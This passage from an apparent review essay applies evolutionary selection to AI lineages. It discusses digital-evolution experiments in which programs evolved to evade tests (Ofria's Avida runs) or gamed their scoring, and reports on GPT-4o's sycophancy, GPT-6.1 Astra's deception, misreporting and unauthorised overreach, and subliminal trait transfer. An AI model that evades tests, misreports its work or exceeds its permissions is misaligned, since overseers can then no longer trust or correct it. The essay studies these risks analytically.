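Lo and Zhao then compare three ways of adapting to this change. In Darwinian evolution, agents keep their inherited behaviour, and one agent in 10,000 has the right behaviour at the start. In Lamarckian evolution, agents also learn and pass on what they have learned, closing 10 per cent of the remaining gap each generation. Rainey thought current language models resemble Lamarckian evolution more than Darwinian. In agent-directed evolution, agents create variants of themselves, keep the one an evaluator judges best, and then learn as well.

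The loss falls to 1 per cent of its initial value in about 145 generations under Darwinian evolution, 22 under Lamarckian evolution and 6 under agent-directed evolution with one variant, or about 4 with ten variants. Roughly 114 of the 145 Darwinian generations are due to the rarity of the right behaviour at the start, a delay that a learning lineage avoids because it is not limited to spreading behaviour that already exists.

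This ranking does not always hold, because in this example learning is faster than pure selection in the long run only if it closes more than 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation. Weaker learning improves poorly adapted agents enough to slow their replacement by better ones, but not enough to make up for the delay. Search always speeds up adaptation in the model, because Lo and Zhao assume that every variant is a move in the right direction.

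That assumption fails if the evaluator has the wrong target. Suppose the right fraction is 60 per cent but the evaluator prefers agents closer to 50. Learning and search then bring the lineage to 50 as fast as they would have brought it to 60, and more search gets it there sooner. Its measured performance keeps improving while it still loses 0.020 in growth per generation.

The population can still recover if some other lineage has the right behaviour, because that lineage grows slightly faster. In this example, a lineage that starts with one agent in 10,000 would need around 450 generations to catch up. Recovery also requires reproduction to depend on real performance. If a company used the same flawed evaluation to train its models and to decide which to deploy, there would be no independent check to correct the errors.

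### Where the models conflict

The papers lead to different advice about evaluation. Harris suggests that people could reduce selection for deceiving them by replacing human judgement with objective, automated tests, though he accepts that AI systems might still exploit weaknesses in the tests. Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program that rewrites its own coding agents. One of its descendants got a perfect score by removing the markers that testers used to detect invented tool use. The test was automated, but its score would still have misled anyone who relied on it. Automation removes the reward for winning over a human judge, while independent checks on real outcomes also address faults in the test.

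The models also differ on what makes a population successful. In Harris's model, copies of the fittest programs take over under locking. If those copies all depended on the same weights and infrastructure, Lo and Zhao would expect them to fail together. With a 5 per cent chance per generation of a failure that destroys every copy, such a lineage would last 20 generations on average. Harris could include such risks in a larger model, but then the programs with the highest fitness in a normal generation would not always be the ones that last.

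The two papers by Lo and Zhao differ on how quickly inherited behaviour can change. In the coexistence paper, it changes only through selection, which can take centuries. In the adaptation paper, AI lineages that could learn which behaviour gets them copied might lose the alignment people had established within a few generations, though developers could restore it just as quickly by retraining. The coexistence paper deals mainly with the covariance term of the Price equation, while the adaptation paper shows how easily changes between parent and offspring can outweigh that term.

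Boudry and Friederich emphasise that companies exchange ideas, but none of the models includes this. Harris explicitly excludes recombination and the merging of code. A company could copy the trait behind a rival's success without taking over the rival's lineage, so traits could spread even while the balance between lineages stayed the same. Harris also assumes that people do not control what AI systems design. This describes a possible future, since developers still choose the data and objectives for training.

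The three papers partly meet Cowen's request. All of them include human choices, and rewards for pleasing behaviour have large effects in the coexistence model. None includes his contracts, because none has AI systems that weigh an offer and respond to it. Selection can partly replace a contract, since rewarding helpful systems makes them more common whether or not they want the reward.

### Which assumptions anyone has measured

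Few of the numbers in these models come from observation. Computers can copy weights exactly, and Lo and Zhao base their 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation on development cycles of three months to a year. The examples of concealed misbehaviour and removed markers show that systems under optimisation pressure can exploit an evaluation. But the papers contain no estimate of how strongly deception, helpfulness or resistance to replacement covaries with a real model's number of successors. Harris does not estimate the probability of a locked copy, and Lo and Zhao chose their rates of learning and search for illustration.

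The risk of shared failure is especially uncertain. Lo and Zhao define such a failure as one that eliminates every instance except those that people restore, and they know of no recorded case. Ordinary outages do not qualify if operators can load the same weights again. No one has measured how accurately people would choose which systems to restore, or how AI activity affects human population growth.

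Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that AI lineages could not restore themselves. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in only 2.4 per cent of the combinations. When they made the ranges for shocks, costs, accuracy and the necessary aligned share all more favourable, the figure was 99.7 per cent. With the original ranges and a 20 per cent reward for helpful systems in normal times, it was 36.4 per cent. Lo and Zhao warn that these percentages describe only the chosen ranges and are not probabilities of what will happen.

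## Experiments with programs that copy themselves

Nobody has measured how traits affect the copying of large models, but researchers have studied the question since about 1990 in much smaller programs that copy themselves. Some are only a few dozen bytes long, but they form real populations in which blind selection can act.

### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs compete for processor time and memory. He wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions. It found its own beginning and end, reserved a free block of memory, copied itself there and started again. The memory held 60,000 instructions, enough for 750 such programs.

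Variation came from errors, which Ray built into the simulated computer at a low rate. A routine called the reaper removed the oldest programs or those that had made the most errors. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that without the reaper the creatures would live forever and leave no room for new ones. Ray designed this environment, but selection within it was blind, because he didn't score programs or choose which ones to copy.

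Ray thought the difference was essential. In most simulations of evolution at the time, the software copied the candidates that met criteria set by its author. He argued that such artificial selection can "never be as creative as natural selection", because the organisms cannot develop their own ways of succeeding.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from researchers who evolve programs, recounts that Tom Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened. Complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing. The best-known result was parasites, programs that had lost their own copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. They could do this because a Tierra program jumps to another instruction by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern, and the match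 may lie inside a neighbouring program. Parasites were shorter than their hosts, so they took less computing time to copy.

Some hosts then evolved patterns that parasites could not match, and some parasites evolved new patterns that matched the hosts' new ones. "Hyper-parasites" took parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves. Other programs ran the code of identical neighbours, which benefited both, until cheaters evolved that took processor time from them. Parasites fit Hendrycks's definition of selfishness, since they spread their own information at the expense of others. They had no survival drive, and programs of a few dozen instructions could hardly contain one.

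Ray ran his programs inside a simulated computer partly for safety. He warned that programs evolving in the machine code of real computers might become viruses that are hard to eradicate because their code keeps changing. But he doubted that such programs would evolve much, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code stops it working. For Tierra he designed a language of only 32 instructions that tolerates errors much better. Even where Lewontin's conditions hold, selection can achieve little if nearly every new variant is broken.

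### Avida

Tierra inspired Avida, which the physicist Christoph Adami created in 1993 with Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown. In *Digital Evolution*, an article about the project, Adami calls Tierra a proof of concept and says he wanted an experimental system comparable to Richard Lenski's work with bacteria.

Avida programs also copy themselves instruction by instruction, and researchers set the rate of copying errors. Once the population is full, each new program replaces a randomly chosen one, according to *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*. Programs that copy themselves faster therefore crowd out slower ones, even though nobody compares them.

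In Avida, researchers can also reward programs for useful work. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, a program that performs a task such as adding two numbers can earn extra processor time and so copy itself faster. People choose which tasks to reward, but not which programs reproduce. This puts Avida between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios, and closer to a market than Tierra is.

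Lenski and colleagues used such rewards to study how complex abilities evolve. The hardest task was to determine whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. About half of the populations evolved a solution, which took between 17 and 43 instructions. Some of the mutations along the way were harmful, and two halved the fitness of the programs that carried them. Harris's model allows for this, because a program with low fitness now may still have the most successful descendants. If researchers had removed every program that did worse than its parent, they would have eliminated some of the lineages that later solved the task.

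### Ofria's test

The experiment most relevant to AI arose from a problem Ofria had while studying how Avida programs cope with high mutation rates. Lehman and colleagues include his account. Programs can evolve to copy themselves faster, by performing rewarded tasks, or to be harmed less by mutations. Ofria wanted to study only the second effect, so he tried to prevent any increase in copying speed.

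Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise, the system returned it to the population. Copying speed stayed constant at first, as he intended, but later began to rise.

Ofria found that he had given programs the same inputs in every test. The population had evolved to stop copying itself when those inputs appeared, so its programs seemed not to reproduce during tests. Outside the tests, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

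| Mutant | In the test | In the population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faster than its parent | Slow | Slow | Passes, but loses ground to faster programs |
| Faster everywhere | Fast | Fast | Deleted |
| Faster, but stops on the test inputs | Does not copy | Fast | Passes and spreads |

He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main population. This helped, but copying speeds still rose because programs evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of seeming slow in the test, and if it passed, it could still benefit from the tasks afterwards.

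Human selection and natural selection acted on the same population at once. Ofria's rule removed programs that copied themselves quickly, while competition for space favoured them. A mutant that copied itself slowly in the test and quickly outside it did well under both kinds of selection, and it did not have to know it was being tested.

The timing of the test also helped the faster programs. Ofria's system tested a program only when it mutated, so accurate copies of a program that had passed could spread without another test. Suppose a mutant makes 10 per cent more copies per generation than its rivals and has a 50 per cent chance of failing the test. If it is tested only once, its expected number of descendants overtakes that of an ordinary program after eight generations, because 0.5 × 1.1⁸ is about 1.07. If every descendant were tested in every generation, with the same chance of failing,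 the mutant would need to make more than twice as many copies as its rivals to overtake them.

In the screening example for AI models, the hiding variants were present from the start, and testing alone did not make them more common in the whole population. In Ofria's population, the evasive behaviour arose by mutation during the experiment and became common because the programs that had it copied themselves quickly. His case answers part of Boudry and Friederich's objection that a system must already be selfish before it can hide its selfishness. Selection can produce evasion from random changes if programs reproduce outside the test and can detect something that differs between the test and the setting where they reproduce.

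AI developers usually control what happens after a test as well, since a model that passes does not then copy itself. But if users reward a trait that safety tests penalise, a version that shows the trait only in ordinary use still has the same advantage as Ofria's mutants. The main difference is that developers choose among a handful of versions, so random variation has far fewer chances to produce such a version, and training would have to produce it instead.

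Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any program that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors. He now judged programs by how they performed in the population rather than in a separate test. To use a similar method, AI developers would need to keep records of descent, as Rana and Singh propose, and monitor models after release. Ofria had an advantage over AI developers, though, because he wanted to suppress a single trait that he could measure exactly.

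His story is an anecdote that doesn't include the number of runs or generations. Lehman and colleagues also chose it from 90 submissions because it was surprising. The story shows that selection can produce programs that evade a test, but not how often this happens.

### Replicators from random code

In Tierra and Avida, a person wrote the first program that could copy itself. For *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues instead filled a simulated "primordial soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. They treated each string as a program in a very simple language, in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. The simulation repeatedly picked two strings at random, joined them end to end, ran the result as one program and split it back into two. The programs could overwrite their own code and their partner's, so one string could end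 up as a copy of the other.

Nobody scored the programs or rewarded any behaviour, but self-copying programs still took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of runs. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers switched off random mutation. When runs lasted only 128 rounds, self-copying programs took over in 3 of 1,000. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another, not because of lucky starting strings or random mutation.

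Two of them took part in a study that revised this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) point out in *BFF* that the earlier work detected replicators only after they had taken over. They tested for self-copying directly, which let them separate a replicator's first appearance from its spread. In the soup, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million programs had been tested. Purely random strings took about 29 million, but random strings in which half the bytes were instructions took only about 450,000. Interaction between programs is therefore no better at finding replicators than a well-chosen random process, although replicators still need interaction to take over the soup.

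A new replicator often disappears. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues added one handwritten replicator to a soup of random programs, it took over in only 22 per cent of short runs. The program it is paired with may destroy it, since that program's code runs first half the time. The programming language also affects whether replicators arise. The researchers never saw one arise in a language called SUBLEQ, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could write by hand was 60 bytes long, and a modified version of the language that allowed one of 25 bytes also produced none.

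*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares this result with earlier work by Barricelli, whose self-copying structures also arose from simple rules of interaction without anyone designing them. These experiments weaken the assumption that someone has to write self-copying software, but only for languages in which a working replicator is very short.

### When useful programs also have to copy themselves

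None of the random soups had a reward for usefulness, the main thing people reward in AI. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added one in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes, written in the machine language of the Z80, an 8-bit processor. The programs were divided among 32 separate grids, each with its own polynomial to calculate.

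In each round, every program had a 1 in 64 chance of a random change to one byte. The simulation then ran each program alone on three sample inputs. Programs that gave the right answers had a 70 to 100 per cent chance of being run with a partner, depending on how quickly they finished, and the others had a 30 per cent chance. Correct answers thus gave a program up to about 3.3 times as many opportunities to copy itself, but it still needed its own code to make the copies.

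Over a million rounds, evolution regularly produced programs that could both copy themselves and solve their task. But the earliest successful replicators needed nearly all of their 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for arithmetic. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Replicators overwrote programs that solved their task but could not copy themselves, despite the researchers' reward.

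Later replicators used a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so they needed only a few bytes for copying and had room left to solve tasks. They also withstood mutations better and took over even in runs without tasks, but rewarding solved tasks made this happen much sooner. When the researchers removed that instruction and similar ones, a more complicated copying loop evolved instead. It consistently took over when tasks were rewarded, but without the reward it had not fully taken over after ten million rounds.

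Some programs also evolved to behave differently when tested. One of the processor's registers held the sample input, a number from 0 to 15, during the test, but always held zero during an encounter with a partner. In a minority of runs, programs evolved that stopped early whenever this register was not zero, which saved time in the test without affecting their copying. This became more common as the researchers increased the penalty for slow answers.

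This case only partly resembles Ofria's, because these programs gave correct answers and concealed nothing that the researchers were trying to remove. But the experiment shows that a population can evolve a response to being tested with only a single number that differs between the two settings and a small advantage for responding to it.

Cicala and colleagues also ran a version in which the simulation did the copying. Whenever it ran a program with a partner, it overwrote the partner with an exact copy of the program. This version solved more of the difficult tasks, because programs could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic and passed their solutions on intact. In this experiment, then, people who want capable software gain nothing by letting it reproduce on its own, which supports Boudry's view that AI developers have good reason to remain breeders. However, the tasks were simple polynomials,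 and the result might differ for harder problems.

### Evolutionary search as a tool

Engineers have long used evolution in the way that Ray criticised. They write a fitness function, which scores candidates such as lens designs, robot designs or pieces of code. A program generates many candidates, keeps the ones that score best and alters those to make the next generation. The candidates do not copy themselves. This is artificial selection because the engineers choose the criterion, even though software applies it automatically.

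Selection among programs often produces something other than what the engineers wanted. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores them by the number of tests they pass. One test checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted. In another experiment, researchers compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the comparison then gave it and the other candidates perfect scores.

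Engineers can usually correct such errors by changing the score, because they still control the copying, but the first change may not work. One researcher tried to evolve simulated creatures that jump, and scored them by the height of their centre of gravity. Some runs produced tall towers that didn't move. He then scored them by how far the lowest block rose from the ground, and got tall creatures that fell over and swung that block into the air.

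Selection of this kind does not inherently favour self-preservation. Researchers at the University of Freiburg evolved a program to play the video game Q\*bert. It repeatedly lured an enemy off the platform and fell with it. The player normally loses a life by falling, but a bug prevented this, and each fall earned points. Selection was based on points rather than survival, so it favoured a program that kept jumping off the platform.

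### Persistence, generations and cost

When programs copy themselves, selection favours traits that keep a lineage going, even if those traits don't protect the individual. At high mutation rates, Avida programs that copied themselves slowly but tolerated mutations could outcompete faster, more fragile ones. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* calls this effect "survival of the flattest". Harris's example of the two fitness peaks shows the same effect.

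Resistance to change can evolve in the same way. In early experiments on evolving computer code, programs kept growing because they filled up with instructions that did nothing. A random change was then less likely to hit anything important, so offspring were more likely to work. In another experiment, researchers let the mutation rate evolve, expecting this to improve adaptation. Instead, mutation stopped completely because most mutations are harmful in the short run, and the population could no longer adapt. Nothing in these lineages represented modification or had a preference about it, although an observer might describe them as protecting themselves from it.

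A trait can also persist because it is hard to separate from something essential. Researchers using a system called Aevol evolved digital organisms that released a substance beneficial to their neighbours, then made the substance more burdensome to produce. Most populations soon lost the trait. Some kept it, even when the researchers repeated the experiment, because the code for the substance overlapped with code the organisms needed for their metabolism. Mutations that removed the trait usually damaged the metabolic code too. A developer trying to remove an unwanted trait from a model could face a similar problem if the trait depends on the same weights as a useful ability.

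All these results depended on large numbers of varied copies that took little computation to make. Avida generations typically last a few seconds, according to *The Roles of Standing Genetic Variation and Evolutionary History in Determining the Evolvability of Anti-Predator Strategies*. In Tierra, the shortest program that could copy itself went from 80 instructions to 22 overnight, over more than 1,500 generations. AI models would need 375 years to go through 1,500 generations at one new version every three months, the shortest development cycle that Lo and Zhao consider.

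Large models also vary differently from these programs, because copies of the weights are normally exact and a useful variant usually requires further training, which costs money and moves the model towards a target that somebody has set. Each running copy needs expensive hardware, whereas hundreds of Tierra programs fitted into 60,000 bytes of memory. Training can change a model far more in one step than a mutation changes an Avida program, so a trait could appear in AI without thousands of generations of selection. But that trait would then come from training, and experiments with self-copying programs provide little evidence about which traits training produces.

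## How deployed models spread, and who decides

A company trains a commercial AI model, decides whether to release it, and starts or stops the copies that run on its computers, whereas Tierra's programs copied themselves. People make these decisions deliberately, but they rely on tests, customers' ratings and, increasingly, other AI models, and they do not always get the traits they expect.

OpenAI's GPT-4o has one of the most complete public records. OpenAI launched it in ChatGPT in May 2024, updated it several times, withdrew one update, removed the model, brought it back, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

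### Choosing between versions of GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes a new version of a model. Engineers start with a base model trained to predict text, then fine-tune it by training it further on good responses written by people or existing models. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many prompts. OpenAI scores each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

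OpenAI's staff test many small changes to this process separately and combine the promising ones into a single candidate. They test the candidate on mathematics, coding and conversation, check it for safety, and have experts talk to it. OpenAI then gives the candidate to a small share of users in place of the current version and compares how the two groups rate and use their versions. After that, the company decides which version to run.

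In terms of the Price equation, reinforcement learning is a change between a model and its successor, and the launch decision is selection between versions. Users' opinions affect both the training and the launch decision, and in April 2025 they pushed both towards flattery.

The April update added a reward for answers that got a thumbs-up from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The results of the tests required for launch looked good, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. The users who tried the candidate seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users and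 launched it.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the update was clearly causing problems, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit them. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had selected a version that users liked, and it also turned out to flatter them. This resembles Darwin's unconscious selection, in which breeders change a breed without meaning to, except that OpenAI had some warning. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and testers had doubts about this version in particular. But OpenAI gave these warnings too little weight in its rules for choosing a version.

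The episode is evidence that human selection can favour a trait the selectors do not want, and it shows how quickly they can reverse it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The company could change the model for all of them in a day because it ran every copy and had kept the older weights. Users who preferred the flattering version could not keep it running.

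OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it will block a launch over such problems even when user ratings are good. That should help with sycophancy, but another trait that pleases users could get through in the same way if no test measures it.

### A version that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September because of how the model had behaved in internal tests. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, misreported what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking back.

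Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had made progress on what it calls "model laziness", a tendency to put in less effort when a task gets difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company then had to choose between a more persistent model and one that reliably avoided unauthorised actions.

Müller and colleagues fear this kind of link between traits, in which a developer selects for ability and gets less control. Here OpenAI noticed the problem before customers had the model, and selected against it. OpenAI was looking for this fault, but it had not been looking for sycophancy in 2025. The accounts of Astra come from the company and the press and give no figures, so they do not show how strongly persistence and overreach are linked, or whether better training could separate them.

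Mint also reports a related tendency in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, it was more likely than the older models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others depend on. The institute's simulations and OpenAI's internal tests measured different things, so the two results do not form a trend, but they do show that a more capable version can replace a better-behaved one.

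A shelved model can still have descendants. If OpenAI trains GPT-6.1 Astra's weights further and releases the result, the new model may inherit its other traits along with whatever remains of the overreach. If OpenAI goes back to an older model instead, the line ends with GPT-6.1 Astra. Retraining might remove the overreach or merely make it less visible in tests, and the reports of a model that misreports its own actions are poor evidence of which has happened.

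### Defaults and customers

Once a company has released a model, the default setting largely determines how many people use it. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says organisations' workspaces automatically use the newest models. Organisations that rely on an older model can turn it on, but only for a limited transition period. Individuals had less choice. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could select a model in ChatGPT, while everyone else used the one OpenAI assigned.

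Businesses that pay for models directly can compare them, and their choices look different. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, published figures from the payments company Ramp, which tracks billing by 70,000 firms that use its cards. They show how spending on Anthropic's Claude models was divided in July 2026:

| Model | Share of spending |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% |
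| Fable 5 | 8.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 6.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.6% |
| Opus 5 | 3.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.7% |

Five versions of Opus were in paid use at once, and Opus 4.7 earned only a quarter as much as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. So a newer version does not automatically replace an older one when customers can choose. Opus 5 looks unpopular only because it came out on 24 July. If firms spent evenly through the month, it received about 14 per cent of spending on the days it was available.

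Willison thinks that Fable 5's high price limited its use. Price also distorts these figures as a measure of copying, because a dollar buys less work from an expensive model than from a cheap one. Fable 5 therefore probably did less than 8 per cent of the work.

Price matters more when models are hard to tell apart by quality. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a model that is *d* points ahead should win a fraction

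$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

of votes. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 and OpenAI's 1,481. The formula gives Anthropic's model 53 per cent of votes between the two. Even against DeepSeek's best model, at 1,424, it would win only 61 per cent. A preference this weak could still decide which model spreads if nothing else differed, but cost, reliability and defaults do differ. Stanford HAI concludes that competition is shifting towards cost, reliability and performance in particular fields.

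### The removal and return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some of them had grown attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style.

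On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, planned for 13 February. It gave a more sober account of users' reasons for wanting to keep the model, saying that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and Techzine reports that OpenAI considered GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 good enough to make the transition workable.

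The 0.1 per cent figure understates demand for GPT-4o, because most of the people it counts may have had no way to choose the model. For example, if one user in 20 paid for a plan that offered GPT-4o, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could select it. But even 2 per cent is a small group, and OpenAI has to pay for the computers and staff that keep an old model running.

GPT-4o comes close to being selfish by Hendrycks's definition, which covers a chatbot that people cannot bear to lose. Its manner kept it in ChatGPT for six more months, against the interests of a company that had wanted to simplify its product. But all the resistance came from customers, whose protest did not depend on the model valuing its own existence. The protest would not have helped a cold, indifferent model that strongly wanted to survive.

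OpenAI made the decision each time, but in August it reversed course after customers objected. The speed of the reversal suggests that the company had not foreseen how strongly they would react. By February it had a successor in place and knew what to expect, and customers' attachment to the model was no longer enough to keep it available.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that GPT-4o and the other models retired from ChatGPT remain available through the API, which programmers use to run models in their own software. The April rollback and the August return had also depended on OpenAI keeping weights that it was no longer using for most customers. Storing weights is much cheaper than running them, so a developer can easily bring back a line that seems to have died out, which weakens selection against any particular model.

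Some people tried to keep GPT-4o going themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, described their efforts shortly before the retirement. OpenAI had not published the weights, so users could imitate the model's manner or reach the original through OpenAI's own service, but they could not make an independent copy. (Characters that users spread from one model to another are a separate case, because they travel as text.)

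### Family trees on Hugging Face

Other developers do publish their weights, which anyone can download and modify. Most use Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and data. A model's page often records which model it was made from, so researchers can draw family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covered 1.86 million models on the site and was the largest study of AI descent at the time.

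A new model can descend from an old one in several ways. People can fine-tune the old model's weights on new data, add a small set of extra weights called an adapter, merge its weights with those of other models, or quantize it, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its 18 immediate offspring, 13 were quantized copies and five were fine-tuned models. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had offspring of their own. Some other recorded lines are nearly 40 generations deep.

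To measure inheritance, Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptions that Hugging Face stores for each model, which cover details such as its licence, languages, task and software. They converted this text, which they called the model's DNA, into a list of term frequencies, gave rare terms more weight, and calculated how closely the lists of two models matched. For this part of the study they used only fine-tuned models, which are more likely than quantized copies or adapters to have further descendants.

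Related models had considerably more similar descriptions than random pairs, and similarity generally fell as more generations separated two models. This is evidence of heredity, but it is weaker than Lewontin's condition needs, because a random pair may consist of an image generator from 2022 and a chatbot from 2025. A stricter test would compare a chatbot's resemblance to its own parent with its resemblance to unrelated chatbots from the same month.

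Two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more similar to each other than either was to the parent. This does not fit ordinary descent, in which each child inherits its parent's traits with a few random changes. Siblings would then be less similar to each other than to the parent, because each would have different changes.

A simple calculation shows what the result requires. Suppose a parent lacks some tag, and each of its children independently acquires the tag with probability *m*. A child matches its parent with probability 1 − *m*. Two siblings match if both acquire the tag or neither does, which has probability *m*² + (1 − *m*)². Siblings are then more alike than parent and child when

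$$m^2 + (1-m)^2 > 1 - m$$

which is true only if *m* is more than one half. Many features must therefore change in the same way in most children. Licences cannot be the main cause, since only 15 per cent of 320,065 recorded parent-child pairs had different licences. A likelier cause is that people use the same software to fine-tune models and describe the results. About 30 per cent of derivative models had documentation that contained a phrase such as "automatically generated". If so, the resemblance between siblings is partly a resemblance between forms that the same program filled in, and says less about how the models behave.

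The changes also had consistent directions. Laufer and colleagues counted how often each of the 20 most common licences changed into each of the others. They found an ordering of the licences that matched 94 per cent of the prevailing directions and 84 per cent of the individual changes, compared with about half if changes were random. Models moved from restrictive or commercial licences towards permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms. Descendants also listed fewer languages, increasingly only English, and their documentation was on average about half as long as the parent's.

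Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressures or developers' habits cause these trends. The trends are differences between parent models and their own children, so they belong to the same part of the Price equation as deliberate retraining and are not evidence of selection in the narrow sense. Showing selection would require finding that models with permissive licences leave more descendants than models with restrictive ones, which the study did not test.

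It did find that the image generator FLUX.1-dev had the most immediate offspring, while the most downloaded model was one that detects sexually explicit images. A model can therefore have many users but few descendants. A trait that made it popular would then be common among running copies but not among later models.

### Who downloads what

Downloads are the closest thing to a count of an open model's copies. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) obtained Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025, which covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day.

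A few models spread far more than the rest. Only 2,875 models, about 0.3 per cent of those in the study, ranked among the 200 most downloaded in any of the 265 weeks, but they accounted for half of all downloads. Differential reproduction is therefore very strong among open models, even if much of it depends on who published them and when.

The leading developers also changed. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent, American developers had 15.8 per cent, and unaffiliated users had a third. The most downloaded publisher in that last group, with 16.4 per cent, was an online community that repackages other developers' models for use on ordinary computers. Longpre and colleagues describe such groups as a new layer between the original developers and users.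 People who get a model this way depend on a choice made by someone who did not help train it.

Not every download reflects a choice. Longpre and colleagues found that automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads the small model OPT-125M whenever its developers' systems test new code. Somebody chose that model once, and the downloads have repeated automatically since then. To reduce the distortion, the researchers based many of their results only on downloads within a year of a model's creation.

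A model can persist because other things depend on it. OPT-125M, for example, stayed in circulation because it was in a script that nobody had a reason to change. Its behaviour played no part, and it did not have to be useful to customers.

### Inheritance through a model's output

Models can also inherit traits without inheriting weights. In distillation, developers train a student model to imitate the output of a teacher model, usually because the teacher is better or more expensive to run. The student picks up the teacher's visible habits along with its skills. Fine-tuning a model on responses from existing models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, can pass on traits in the same way.

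Developers can read the training text and remove habits they dislike, but they may miss some traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment by Cloud and colleagues that drew attention to this in 2025. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats, then had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discarded anything except numbers and separators and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about cats or any words in the teacher's answers, yet it became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found it reliably in GPT-4o and the related GPT-4.1 models.

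Their explanation relies on teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose that extra training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On a given prompt, its output then differs from the student's by roughly *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how much each weight affects the output. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is a small positive number. The product of this change with the teacher's is

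$$\Delta^{\top}\,(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2$$

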